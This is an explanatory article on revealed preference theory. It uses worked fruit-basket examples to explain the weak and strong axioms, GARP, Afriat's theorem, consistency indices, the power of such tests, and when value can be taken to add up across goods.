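# Inferring values from choices: revealed preference and its assumptions of stable, additive value

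## What it means to infer value from choice

Revealed preference is a method of inferring what an agent values from what it chooses. The agent may be a shopper, a household or anything else that takes one option when it could have had another. Economists developed the method to study consumer demand, where the choices are purchases.

Suppose someone chooses 3 apples over 2 pears on Monday, and 2 pears over 2 apples on Tuesday. Assume that every apple is worth the same amount, *a*, to this person, that every pear is worth the same amount, *p*, and that neither value changed overnight. Leaving ties aside, Monday's choice implies that 3*a* > 2*p*, so a pear is worth less than 1.5 apples. Tuesday's choice implies that 2*p* > 2*a*, so a pear is worth more than 1 apple.

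Suppose the third apple is worth half as much as the first, perhaps because the person is nearly full by then, while the second apple still counts in full and the pears still count equally. Three apples are then worth 2.5 first apples, so Monday's choice gives 2*p* < 2.5*a*, and the upper bound falls to 1.25. The lower bound stays at 1 because there was no third apple on offer on Tuesday. If the second apple were also worth only three quarters of the first, three apples would be worth 2.25 first apples and two would be worth 1.75, which puts a pear between 0.875 and 1.125 first apples. We could then no longer infer from the same choices that a pear is worth more than the first apple.

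Suppose instead that the person's tastes changed overnight. Each choice then bounds the value of a pear only on the day it was made, and the observer can't combine the two bounds into an interval without knowing how the value changed. If the observer knows that pears gain a fifth in value relative to apples on Tuesday, say because they have ripened, then 1.2 times Monday's value must be more than 1 apple. Monday's value is therefore between about 0.83 and 1.5 apples.

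### Options, preferences and utility

The *choice set* is the set of options open to the agent at the moment of choice. On Monday it held 3 apples and 2 pears. A choice is evidence only about the options in the set. If someone takes 3 apples from a shop with no pears, that choice doesn't show how much they value pears. For a shopper, the choice set is the budget set, every basket of goods the shopper can afford at the going prices. Outside a laboratory, the observer often has to guess what the choice set was. Someone who buys an orange has passed over the shop's other fruit, the shop next door, and the option of keeping the money.

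A *preference* ranks one option above another. Whether it is a state of mind or only a pattern in behavior is disputed. An observer infers a *revealed preference* from what the agent chose when other options were available, and a *stated preference* from what the agent says it would choose or how it rates the options. Stated and revealed preferences can differ. If the person in the example had said on Sunday that a pear was worth 2 apples, we would expect them to choose 2 pears over 3 apples on Monday, which they did not do.

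*Utility* is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. When utility is *ordinal*, only the order of the numbers matters. In the fruit example, constant tastes are enough to rank 3 apples first, 2 pears second and 2 apples third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The person never chose between 3 apples and 2 apples, but the ranking of those two follows from *transitivity*, the rule that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.

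*Cardinal* utility also makes the size of differences meaningful. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but two gaps that are equal on one scale are equal on the other. A claim such as "the third apple adds half as much as the first" needs cardinal utility because it compares two differences.

Some economists deny that choices can ever support such a claim. Lionel Robbins thought he could judge that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Murray Rothbard, in *Utility Theory*, the third part of an essay on welfare economics, answered with a point he credited to Oskar Lange. A choice reveals which painting ranks higher but not by how much, so whatever Robbins felt about the distances was psychology, not economics. For choices among three whole paintings, this seems right. In the apple example,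 the two choices supplied only a ranking, and the observer got the interval from 1 to 1.5 by assuming how apples add up, so a critic could accept both choices and still reject the interval.

### Stability, linearity and additivity

*Stability* is the assumption that the values behind different choices are the same, or change in a way the model predicts. Without it, an observer cannot pool choices, and a single choice reveals very little. Economists relied on stability to study demand well before anyone spoke of revealed preference. According to *Surveys in Applied Economics: Models of Consumer Behaviour*, fitting a single demand equation ideally requires stable consumer preferences, a uniform good that is easy to count, and large swings in supply that do not depend on the current price. Farm staples come closest to meeting these conditions, which is partly why economists studied them first.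 In 1907, for instance, Benini estimated a demand function for coffee in Italy.

*Linear aggregation* is the assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the amounts of its parts, each multiplied by a fixed weight. For a basket with *A* apples and *P* pears it gives

U = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*P*,

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the values of one apple and one pear. *Additive separability* is the assumption that the value of a whole is a sum of separate values, one for each part:

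U = *f*(*A*) + *g*(*P*).

Here *f* and *g* can be curves, so each further apple may add less value than the last. The version of the example in which the third apple is worth half as much is therefore additive but not linear. Linearity is a stronger assumption than additivity, because every linear utility function is additive but most additive functions are not linear. People often assume linearity when they have grounds only for additivity.

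If every apple adds the same value but the second pear can be worth less than the first, the two choices show that the pair of pears is worth between 2 and 3 apples. They constrain the value of a single pear much less. If the second pear adds as much as the first, one pear is worth between 1 and 1.5 apples, but if the second adds almost nothing, the first could be worth nearly 3.

Additivity is still a substantial assumption, because it rules out any interaction between the parts. Under separability, as Crawford and De Rock (2013) describe it in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, each group of goods has its own utility function, which does not depend on how much the consumer has of goods outside the group. Separability is additive when total utility is the sum of these functions. Someone making a fruit salad will probably violate this assumption, since an apple is worth more to them once they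 also have a pear. Monday's and Tuesday's choices cannot reveal this because every option held only one kind of fruit. The interaction would show only in choices that involve mixed baskets.

The American economist Irving Fisher set out both stability and additivity in a 1927 essay on measuring marginal utility (the value of one more unit of a good). The essay appeared in *Economic essays*, a volume in honour of John Bates Clark. Fisher compared the budgets of three imaginary families in two countries with different prices. He assumed that all three had the same appetites and tastes, and so would respond identically to the same opportunities to spend. This is stability across people instead of across days. He also assumed that a family's want for one more unit of food depended only on how much food it already had, and not on its housing or its neighbours' budgets, which is additive separability.

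Fisher did not assume linearity. In his made-up figures, an 8% rise in the food index, from 300 to 324, cuts the want for one more unit from 1.00 to 0.44 "wantabs", his unit of measurement. Fisher thought that real budgets could supply such a curve, which until then had existed only in textbooks. But the curve depends on assuming that the families have equal tastes. If the family with more food had a smaller appetite, some or all of the drop would be due to that difference and not to the extra food.

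### Samuelson's proposal and the weak axiom

As Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, the economists who founded the theory of consumer choice in the 1870s, among them William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, took utility to be cardinal and tied it to feelings of pleasure and pain. Critics objected that nobody could observe such feelings. In the 1930s and 1940s economists moved to ordinal utility, which kept the consumer's ranking of options but dropped the amounts of utility and the link to pleasure. The ranking was still in the consumer's mind, so the worry about observation remained.

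Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, offered a different starting point in "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour" (1938). Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* describes his aim as doing without utility and any other concept that does not correspond to something observable. Samuelson instead postulated that behaviour is consistent. The name "revealed preference" dates from 1948.

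The postulate is now known as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose an agent chooses *x* when a different option *y* is available. The weak axiom holds if the agent never chooses *y* on another occasion when *x* is available. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe it as a test of the simplest form of the hypothesis that consumers maximise utility. In the fruit example, the person would break the axiom by taking the 2 pears if offered Monday's options again on Wednesday. An observer could run this test without estimating how much a pear is worth, because the axiom concerns only which option the person chooses. The test does require stable tastes, since a person whose tastes changed on Tuesday night might well choose differently on Wednesday.

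Historians disagree about how radical Samuelson meant to be. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews Samuelson's work from his Harvard years and disputes the usual picture of him as a young behaviourist trying to rid economics of utility. Moscati argues that Samuelson had settled on an ordinal-utility approach by about the middle of 1938. In another paper from that year, which Wong quotes, Samuelson presents his proposal as a new set of postulates from which he could build a theory containing "all the elements of the previous analysis". This fits Moscati's reading fairly well, because someone who wanted to throw out the old theory would have had less reason to advertise that all of it could be recovered.

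The weak axiom compares options two at a time, so it misses circles of three or more choices. Suppose a person takes 3 apples over 2 pears, then 2 pears over 5 plums, and then 5 plums over 3 apples. No pair of options comes up twice, so the person has not reversed any choice and the weak axiom holds. Yet no utility numbers fit these choices, because 3 apples would need a higher number than 2 pears, 2 pears a higher number than 5 plums, and 5 plums a higher number than 3 apples. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the *strong axiom of revealed preference*, which rules out circles of any length. Crawford and De Rock attribute the difference between the axioms to transitivity, which the weak axiom does not take into account.

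According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, Houthakker also showed that no stronger test of consistency with utility maximisation is possible. He and Samuelson both assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Later work, which led to Afriat's theorem and the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), deals with the finite records that observers actually have. Revealed preference was supposed to replace utility, but it turned out to describe the same behaviour. *Probabilising the consumer* reports that Samuelson concluded in 1950 that theorists can use either ordinal utility or revealed preferences for a consumer who obeys the strong axiom.

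A person's choices can form a circle even if their preferences were consistent at every moment. For example, they might have a transitive ranking on each of three days, but a different ranking each day. The strong axiom, applied to choices made at different times, tests both whether preferences are consistent at each moment and whether they stay the same over time. Someone can therefore violate it just by changing their tastes, which is not irrational.

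Samuelson's and Houthakker's are two of several versions of revealed preference theory. In *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, Hands (2014) argues that revealed preference is a broad framework containing sharply different theories, rather than a specific theory.

### Three uses of the inferred values

People infer values from choices for at least three purposes: to predict what an agent will choose, to judge what would make the agent better off, and to say what the agent is trying to achieve. An inference can be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

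Prediction requires the fewest assumptions about what preferences are. Crawford and De Rock show how it works for a shopper who faces a new budget. The observer excludes every basket inconsistent with the shopper's past choices. This leaves a set of possible baskets rather than a single one, and more observations can narrow the set. In the fruit example, suppose the person can have 4 apples or 2 pears on Wednesday. An observer who assumes that the person's tastes are stable and that more apples are better than fewer can predict that the person will choose the apples.

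Other predictions depend on the shape of the utility function. Suppose the options on Wednesday are 10 apples and 6 pears. If value is linear, 6 pears are worth less than 9 apples, so the person should take the apples. But if every apple after the second is worth half as much as the first, 10 apples are worth only 6 times as much as the first apple. Six pears are worth more than that, so the person should take the pears. Both models fit the choices on Monday and Tuesday perfectly, but they predict opposite choices on Wednesday.

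Judging an agent's welfare from its choices requires a further assumption, that the agent chooses what is good for it. A person who takes the pears without knowing they are rotten inside has chosen as the model predicted but is worse off. Comparing welfare between people is harder still. Two people might both be willing to trade 1.2 apples for a pear, but this would not show which of them would gain more from a free pear. Hands notes that the move to ordinal utility had already led economists to reject such comparisons as a basis for welfare economics.

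Attributing a goal means saying what the choices are for. The person in the example may have taken the pears on Tuesday because they enjoy pears, or because a guest who enjoys pears was coming to dinner. Either goal could produce the same two choices and the same interval from 1 to 1.5, so an observer cannot tell from the record so far which is right. The two goals would lead to different choices if the guest cancelled. An observer who had only seen the person shop for guests, and who concluded that the person enjoys pears, would be wrong about the goal but would have predicted every choice correctly until that evening.

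## Recovering a ranking from purchases at different prices

Economists who study demand usually have a record of what a shopper bought and what the goods cost at the time. They rarely watch someone choose between 3 apples and 2 pears. They take the budget set to be every basket, usually called a *bundle*, that cost no more than the chosen one.

Suppose an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2 in May, and Ana buys 1 apple and 2 pears. In June the prices swap, and she buys 2 apples and 1 pear. The table gives the cost of each basket in each month, with her purchases in bold.

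| | 1 apple, 2 pears | 2 apples, 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| May prices | **5** | 4 |
| June prices | 4 | **5** |

These choices contradict each other. In May, Ana spent 5 when June's basket would have cost her 4. She could have bought that basket and another apple, so if more fruit is better, she must rank May's basket above June's. By the same reasoning, her choice in June implies that she ranks June's basket above May's.

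Crawford and De Rock describe a general procedure with three steps. First, the observer calculates what every basket would cost at each set of prices. If another basket would have cost no more than the one the shopper bought, the purchased basket is *directly revealed preferred* to it, and *strictly* so if the other basket would have cost less. Second, the observer chains these comparisons by transitivity. Warshall's algorithm, a standard computer routine, finds all the chains efficiently. Third, the observer looks for cycles, in which a chain reveals A to be preferred to B although the shopper bought B when A was cheaper.

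Chaining comparisons detects longer circles that the weak axiom misses. The record of a shopper who also buys plums contains one. An apple, a pear and a plum cost 2, 1 and 2 in July; 2, 2 and 1 in August; and 1, 2 and 2 in September.

| | 2 apples, 1 pear | 2 pears, 1 plum | 1 apple, 2 plums |
|---|---|---|---|
| July prices | **5** | 4 | 6 |
| August prices | 6 | **5** | 4 |
| September prices | 4 | 6 | **5** |

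July's basket is revealed preferred to August's, August's to September's, and September's to July's, which makes a cycle. The weak axiom still holds, because for any two of the baskets, only one was affordable when the shopper bought the other. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that with only two goods, a record that satisfies the weak axiom has no cycles of any length.

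### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which Hal Varian introduced in 1982, forbids any cycle of revealed preference that contains at least one strict step. It is slightly more lenient than the strong axiom, which forbids cycles among different baskets even if every step is a tie. Suppose a pear is always worth 2 apples to someone and costs twice as much as an apple. They are indifferent between all the baskets that use up their budget and may well pick a different one each time, which would break the strong axiom but not GARP.

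Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function in which more is better must satisfy GARP, because a cycle with a strict step would require a basket to have more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. Write **x**ₜ for the basket bought on occasion *t*, **p**ₜ for the prices, and **p**ₜ·**x**ₛ for what basket *s* would have cost at those prices. Afriat's theorem states that, for any finite record of purchases, the following are equivalent:

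1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers *λ*ₜ, one of each per occasion, such that for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*,

   *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ(**p**ₜ·**x**ₛ − **p**ₜ·**x**ₜ).

3. There is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion *t*. The multiplier *λ*ₜ is the marginal utility of money on that occasion, the utility that one more unit of spending would add. The bracket is the extra money that basket *s* would have cost. So the utility of basket *s* can exceed that of basket *t* by at most this extra cost multiplied by the marginal utility of money. If basket *s* was cheaper, the bracket is negative and basket *s* must have less utility than basket *t*.

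For Ana, the inequalities are *u*(June) ≤ *u*(May) − *λ*(May) and *u*(May) ≤ *u*(June) − *λ*(June). Adding them gives *λ*(May) + *λ*(June) ≤ 0, which is impossible because both multipliers are positive.

Now take Ben, who faces the same prices. In May he buys 4 apples and 1 pear for 6, and in June he buys 1 apple and 2 pears for 4. June's basket would have cost him 5 in May, so he prefers May's basket. May's basket would have cost him 9 in June, more than he spent, so June's choice doesn't contradict this. His inequalities are

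*u*(June) ≤ *u*(May) − *λ*(May) and *u*(May) ≤ *u*(June) + 5*λ*(June).

Dziewulski and colleagues prove the theorem with a recipe for solving such inequalities from the top of the ranking down. Give May's basket a utility of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The first inequality then caps the utility of June's basket at −1, so give it −1. The second inequality requires June's multiplier to be at least 0.2, and the recipe never goes below 1, so use 1. (Because both multipliers are equal, Ben's choices also fit quasilinear utility, in which an extra unit of money always adds the same amount.)

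These four numbers are enough to build a utility function for every possible basket, including those Ben never bought. For *A* apples and *P* pears, it is the smaller of two expressions, one for each month:

U = min{*A* + 2*P* − 6, 2*A* + *P* − 5}.

Every basket Ben could afford in May cost at most 6 at May's prices, so *A* + 2*P* − 6 is at most 0, the utility of the basket he bought. Every basket he could afford in June cost at most 4 at June's prices, so 2*A* + *P* − 5 is at most −1, again the utility of the basket he bought. Ben therefore bought the best basket he could afford in each month.

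Each expression is linear, and its weights are one month's prices multiplied by that month's marginal utility of money. Taking the smaller expression makes U *piecewise linear*, so an apple adds 2 to U when Ben has few apples relative to pears, and 1 when he has many. A longer record gives one linear piece for each purchase.

### What the record leaves open

The utility numbers are not unique. Both inequalities still hold if June's basket gets −4 instead of −1 and everything else stays the same. The utility function becomes min{*A* + 2*P* − 6, 2*A* + *P* − 8}. The gap between Ben's two baskets grows from 1 to 4 although his choices are the same, so the numbers are only ordinal.

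The ranking of other baskets can change too. With the original function, 2 apples and 3 pears have a utility of 2, which is more than the 0 for 4 apples and 1 pear. With the new one, they have a utility of −1, which is less. Ben could not afford 2 apples and 3 pears in either month, so his purchases don't show which of the two baskets he prefers.

An observer can recover bounds on Ben's ranking. Every other basket that Ben could have afforded in May ranks no higher than the one he bought, and every basket with more of both fruits ranks higher. The baskets he likes as much as May's lie between these two groups. Crawford and De Rock note that the bounds can be far apart when there are few observations. More observations narrow the bounds, but they identify a single ranking only in the limit, when the record covers prices and quantities completely.

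Purchases at fixed unit prices cannot refute the assumption that a shopper's utility function is *concave*, however many purchases the observer sees. Under a concave function, a mixture of two baskets is at least as good as the worse of the two. The theorem supplies such a function for every record that satisfies GARP, even that of a shopper who would rather have only apples or only pears than some of each.

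They also wouldn't refute anything else without some restriction such as "more is better". A utility function that gives every basket the same number fits any record, since every purchase is then tied for best. It is enough to assume the weaker restriction that for every basket there is a slightly different one the shopper likes more. Either way, the shopper must have something worthwhile to do with leftover money. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which this fails. A shopper spends 3 on one unit of a good when another good costs 2, and spends 3 on one unit of the other good when the prices swap. This violates GARP. But if both goods come only in whole units and leftover money is worth nothing, the choices fit someone who cares only about the total number of units, because 3 buys just one unit of either good.

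The theorem also assumes stable preferences. The utility numbers and multipliers differ between occasions, but they all describe a single utility function, which has to fit every purchase. If Ana could have a different utility function each month, her choices would never conflict, because a single purchase always satisfies GARP. A change of taste between May and June would therefore explain her violation, as it would with the strong axiom.

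If the pooled purchases come from different people instead of different months, GARP tests whether those people have the same tastes, as Irving Fisher assumed his three families did. Crawford and De Rock report that Gross (1995) ran this test on American survey data from 1976 and concluded that people did not share a utility function. This isn't very surprising, since one person with sufficiently unusual tastes is enough to make the whole group fail.

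### Measuring inconsistency

GARP is pass or fail, so a shopper who once overspends by a penny fails just as Ana does. The most common measure of how badly a record fails is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI. It uses a number *e* between 0 and 1, and a basket counts as refused only if it cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. Lowering *e* discards the comparisons in which the refused basket was only a little cheaper. The CCEI is the highest *e* at which GARP holds, or the upper limit of such values if there is no highest one.

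Ana spent 5 each month and refused a basket that cost 4. When *e* is 0.9, the threshold is 4.5. Both refused baskets cost less than that, so the cycle remains. When *e* is 0.8, the threshold is 4 and both comparisons become ties, which GARP permits, so her CCEI is 0.8. Some utility function therefore ranks each of her purchases at least as high as every basket that was at least 20% cheaper.

Another interpretation is that Ana wasted up to 20% of her money, because she could have had a basket she liked at least as much for 4. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) favours this kind of interpretation over changing preferences, on the grounds that it relies only on what an observer can see. That seems too generous, because Ana's purchase of June's basket in June is evidence that she would have liked it in May only if her tastes were the same.

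The CCEI is one of several measures of consistency. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it alongside three others. A higher score on the CCEI or the Houtman–Maks index means more consistency, while a higher score on the other two means less.

| Measure | Definition | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | Highest *e* at which GARP holds | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of the purchases that satisfy GARP together | 0.5 |
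| Money pump index | Profit a trader could make from the cycle, as a share of spending | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost index | Cheapest way to break every cycle by discarding comparisons, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

The money pump index is the share of Ana's spending that an imaginary trader could keep as profit by buying at one month's prices and selling to her at the other's. The trader buys 1 apple and 2 pears for 4 at June's prices and sells them to Ana for 5 at May's. The trader also buys 2 apples and 1 pear for 4 at May's prices and sells them to her for 5 at June's. The profit is 2 and Ana spends 10, so the index is 0.2. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) defines the index for cycles of any length. The shopper who also buys plums loses 1 at each of three steps and spends 15, so the index is again 0.2.

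The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose Ana had bought 3 apples and 1 pear in June, for 7. That basket would have cost 5 in May, the same as the one she bought then, so May's comparison is a tie. June's is strict, because she could have had May's basket for 4. GARP therefore fails, but any *e* below 1 removes the tie and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out this flaw and recommends money pump indices instead. The trader's profit here would be 3 of the 12 she spent, or 25%.

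### When passing the test means something

Passing GARP is weak evidence of consistency if the shopper could hardly have failed. Suppose Ben's income doubles but prices stay the same, and he spends everything both times. His new purchase is revealed preferred to his old one, but he could not have afforded the new one before, so no choice he makes can produce a cycle. Inconsistency can show only when budgets cross, so that each allows some baskets the other does not.

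Even when budget lines cross, a GARP test often fails to detect random choices. A third of the baskets on Ana's May budget line were also affordable in June with money to spare, and a third of those on her June line were likewise affordable in May. A violation requires both choices to fall in these thirds. If fruit can be cut into pieces, someone who picked a random point on each line would violate GARP with probability 1/9 and otherwise appear perfectly consistent.

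Bronars (1987) proposed measuring the *power* of a test by the probability that purely random choices would violate GARP on the same budgets. But nobody thinks inconsistent shoppers choose completely at random, so Andreoni and colleagues (2013) suggested drawing the simulated choices from those that people actually made. They also proposed the *Afriat power index*, which doesn't use random choices and instead measures how far the budgets would have to move before a consistent record violated GARP. Ben's June budget would have to rise from 4 to 9, so we learn little from his passing the test.

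Reinhard Selten proposed a score that accounts for both the pass rate and the difficulty of the test. It is the share of people who passed minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. If everyone passed on Ana's two budgets, the score would be only 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11.

More observations help, though it is hard to say how many are enough. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper who passes the test on ten grocery trips to a student who guesses their way through a ten-question exam. They derive a number of observations that is enough to detect a departure of a given size with a given probability, provided that purchases change smoothly with prices and income. Halving the size of the departure multiplies the main term of this bound by 32 with two goods and by about 8,000 with ten, ignoring logarithmic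 terms. The formula also requires knowing how sharply purchases can respond to prices, which they acknowledge may be difficult in practice.

### An experiment with 1,182 people

Experimenters can make budgets cross often. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 25 budgets to each of 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each round, the participant chose a position on a straight line on a graph, which determined how many points went into each of two accounts. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line acted as a price because it fixed how many points in one account the participant had to give up for one more in the other. The computer drew new lines at random for every round and participant. At the end,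 it paid out one randomly selected round at €0.25 a point.

269 participants (22.8%) had no violations of GARP. Another 265 had violations but scored above 0.95 on the CCEI, a threshold Varian suggested for treating someone as close enough to consistent. The mean score was 0.881, so removing a participant's violations required cutting their budgets by about 12% on average.

These figures look better when compared with random choice. In the online appendix to *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. All of them violated GARP, and their mean CCEI was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. On Selten's measure, a pass rate of 22.8% on this test scores about 0.23, twice what a perfect pass rate would score on Ana's two budgets.

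A participant can get a high score while making poor choices. Someone who always put every point into the same account would score 1. But whenever that account was the more expensive one, they could have had more points, with the same probability, by choosing the other. To detect such choices, the researchers combined each participant's record with a copy in which the accounts and their prices were swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, someone who cared only about the money should have treated them alike. The mean CCEI for the combined records fell to 0.733.

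The researchers also found that people whose CCEI was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. They took this as evidence that the index measures a decision-making ability that applies well beyond the experiment. Chen and colleagues cast doubt on this. They gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 similar budgets and compared the results with two years of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases. Scores from the experiment and the supermarket were uncorrelated on all four measures they used. In a further experiment with 302 customers, scores for decisions about risk, sharing money and food were moderately correlated with each other.

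It therefore seems risky to treat someone's score as a fixed trait. Supermarket scores also varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Some of this variation could reflect poor decisions, but some could reflect people wanting different food in winter, which would still count as inconsistency under GARP.

### Records with many goods

Ana's record has two goods, but a real shopping basket may have dozens, and GARP is easier to satisfy when there are more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that for a fixed number of observations, the share of all possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. In their simplest example, with two budgets, about 82% of possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95% with three.

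Ana's purchases help to explain why. Apples cost half as much in May as in June and pears twice as much, so the average price ratio is 1.25. If she had divided her June spending equally between the fruits, her basket would have cost 1.25 times as much in May, and she couldn't have afforded it. It cost only 0.8 times as much because she had spent four fifths of her money on apples. Crawford and Tian prove that, unless relative prices stay the same, every cycle includes at least one step like this, where the average ratio (after adjusting for the size of the budgets) is above 1 and the shopper has to spend more heavily on goods with low price ratios. With many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it over many of them, so the cost of the basket ends up close to the average. Very few concentrate spending enough on the goods with low ratios to complete a cycle.

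The result assumes that prices keep varying across goods as more goods are added, but that no price ratio becomes extreme. To see how much the result matters in practice, Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation based on grocery purchases by 2,100 households in Denver. With 10 observations, more than 90% of possible choices passed once there were 9 goods, and more than 95% once there were 11. Even with 50 observations, 95% passed once there were 20 goods. Fewer possible choices passed when budgets were drawn as in the Dutch experiment, but with 20 goods about 60% still did.

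These percentages are based on the assumption that every division of the budget is equally likely. Real shoppers often spend most of their money on a few goods, which may make their inconsistencies easier to detect. Even so, passing GARP on ten weeks of itemised groceries is almost no evidence that a household maximises anything.

Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming more about preferences. In a simulation with 24 goods and 10 observations, 99.96% of possible choices satisfied GARP. When Crawford and Tian divided the goods into six groups of four and required additive separability between the groups, the share that passed fell to 0.5%. Under weak separability, which lets the group utilities combine in other ways, it was at most 7%. But a shopper who satisfies GARP and fails the stricter test may still have consistent preferences. Someone making a fruit salad, for example, may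 value one fruit more when they have others to go with it.

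## Adding up value across goods and features

GARP tests whether some increasing utility function fits a shopper's purchases. It doesn't restrict how apples, pears and money combine in that function, so an analyst who relies on it gets at most a ranking. Stronger assumptions about the form of utility allow stronger conclusions. The table lists four forms, for a person with *A* apples, *P* pears and *m* in money left over.

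| Form | Utility | What an analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing utility | U(*A*, *P*, *m*) | Which options rank higher |
| Additively separable | *f*(*A*) + *g*(*P*) + *h*(*m*) | How options for one part rank, whatever the other parts are, and how gaps in value compare |
| Quasilinear | *u*(*A*, *P*) + *m* | How much money one basket is worth relative to another |
| Linear | *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*P* + *m* | How much money any amount of either fruit is worth |

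Quasilinear utility is additive between fruit and money, and every unit of money counts equally. But apples and pears can interact inside *u*, the utility from fruit, so the values of the two fruits don't necessarily add up.

Ben's purchases show how restrictive linearity is. He bought both fruits in May, when a pear cost twice as much as an apple, and again in June, when an apple cost twice as much as a pear. With fixed weights, he would buy both only if they gave equal value for money, so a pear would have to be worth two apples in May and half an apple in June. No linear utility function fits both purchases, although a quasilinear one does.

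### When separate values exist

Suppose someone prefers red wine to white with beef, and white to red with fish. They rank beef with red first, fish with white second, fish with red third and beef with white last. This ranking is perfectly consistent, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent it. But no separate values for wine and food add up to it. The beef meals require

red + beef > white + beef,

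so red must be worth more than white. The fish meals require

white + fish > red + fish,

so white must be worth more than red.

The ranking violates *preferential independence*, which requires a person to rank the options for one part the same way whatever the other parts are. If this condition holds, an analyst who has seen someone choose a wine with beef can predict which wine they will choose with fish.

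When bundles have only two parts, independence does not guarantee that values are additive. Suppose someone always wants more of each fruit and prefers 1 pear to 1 apple. When they already have one of each, they would rather add a second pear than a second apple, but they prefer 2 apples to 2 pears. Their ranking can be transitive, and it satisfies independence because more of either fruit is better however much of the other they have. But if the values were additive, the first pear would be worth more than the first apple and the second pear more than the second apple, so they would prefer 2 pears to 2 apples.

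*Double cancellation* rules this out. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be three amounts of one good, and *x*, *y* and *z* three amounts of another. If (*a*, *y*) ranks at least as high as (*b*, *x*), and (*b*, *z*) ranks at least as high as (*c*, *y*), then (*a*, *z*) must rank at least as high as (*c*, *x*). If values are additive, summing the first two comparisons puts the values of *b* and *y* on both sides, where they cancel and leave the third comparison. In the fruit example, *a*, *b* and *c* are 0, 1 and 2 apples, and *x*, *y* and *z* are 0, 1 and 2 pears.

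Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved in 1964 that cancellation guarantees an additive utility function for two parts, given some technical conditions. The main ones are that a change in one part can always make up for a change in the other, and that no difference in value is infinitely larger than another. Gérard Debreu had shown in 1960 that if at least three parts matter and preferences are continuous, independence for every group of parts guarantees an additive utility function.

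These results bear on Rothbard's claim that choices reveal only rankings. Suppose someone has 2 pears and no apples, and would just be willing to give up a pear for an apple. If they had 2 pears and 1 apple, they would just be willing to give up a pear for two more apples. Under additivity, the first apple is therefore worth exactly as much as the second and third together, because either gain makes up for losing the same pear. The analyst can thus compare differences in the value of apples, as well as rank bundles, without asking the person how they feel. Luce and Tukey's theorem implies that the separate values are unique once the analyst picks a zero for each good or feature and a common unit.

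Rothbard could reply that adding is a convention, because the same ranking also fits a model that multiplies separate values. In that model, the first apple and the next two raise utility by equal ratios instead of equal amounts. This seems right, but the choices still support a claim about apples that a ranking of whole baskets alone would not.

It also means that an interaction in the utility numbers does not by itself refute additivity. If someone's utility is *A* × *P*, a second apple adds 1 when they have 1 pear and 3 when they have 3 pears. But as long as every basket has some of each fruit, the additive utility log *A* + log *P* ranks the baskets in the same order. A test of additivity therefore has to be based on patterns in the ranking, like the one with beef and fish.

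### Testing additivity with purchases

A shopper's purchases can violate additivity without violating GARP. Suppose an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and Cara buys 4 apples and 1 pear. The price of an apple then falls to 1, and she buys 3 apples and 4 pears. Her second basket would have cost 10 on the first trip, when she spent 9, so her choices form no preference cycle and satisfy GARP.

On the first trip, Cara bought a fourth apple when she could have had a second and third pear for the same money. On the second trip, she bought a fourth pear when she could have had a fourth apple. If the value she gets from each fruit doesn't depend on how much she has of the other, the fourth pear must be worth at least as much to her as the second and third together. That is impossible if each further pear adds no more value than the one before. An interaction between the fruits could explain her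 choices, since she may have less use for a fourth apple when she has plenty of pears.

A recipe that needs four pears could do the same. Castillo and Freer (2021) point out in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* that Hal Varian's 1983 test of additivity assumes diminishing returns within each part. His test would therefore reject Cara's record. Polisson's test, in *A lattice test for additive separability* (2018), drops this assumption but requires each part to be a single good. Castillo and Freer also cite Federico Echenique's proof that a fully general test of separability is not computationally feasible.

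### Measuring value in money

In Afriat's inequalities, each purchase has its own marginal utility of money, *λ*ₜ. Under quasilinear utility, these multipliers must all be equal. If we measure utility in money, they are all 1, and the inequalities become

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ **p**ₜ·(**x**ₛ − **x**ₜ).

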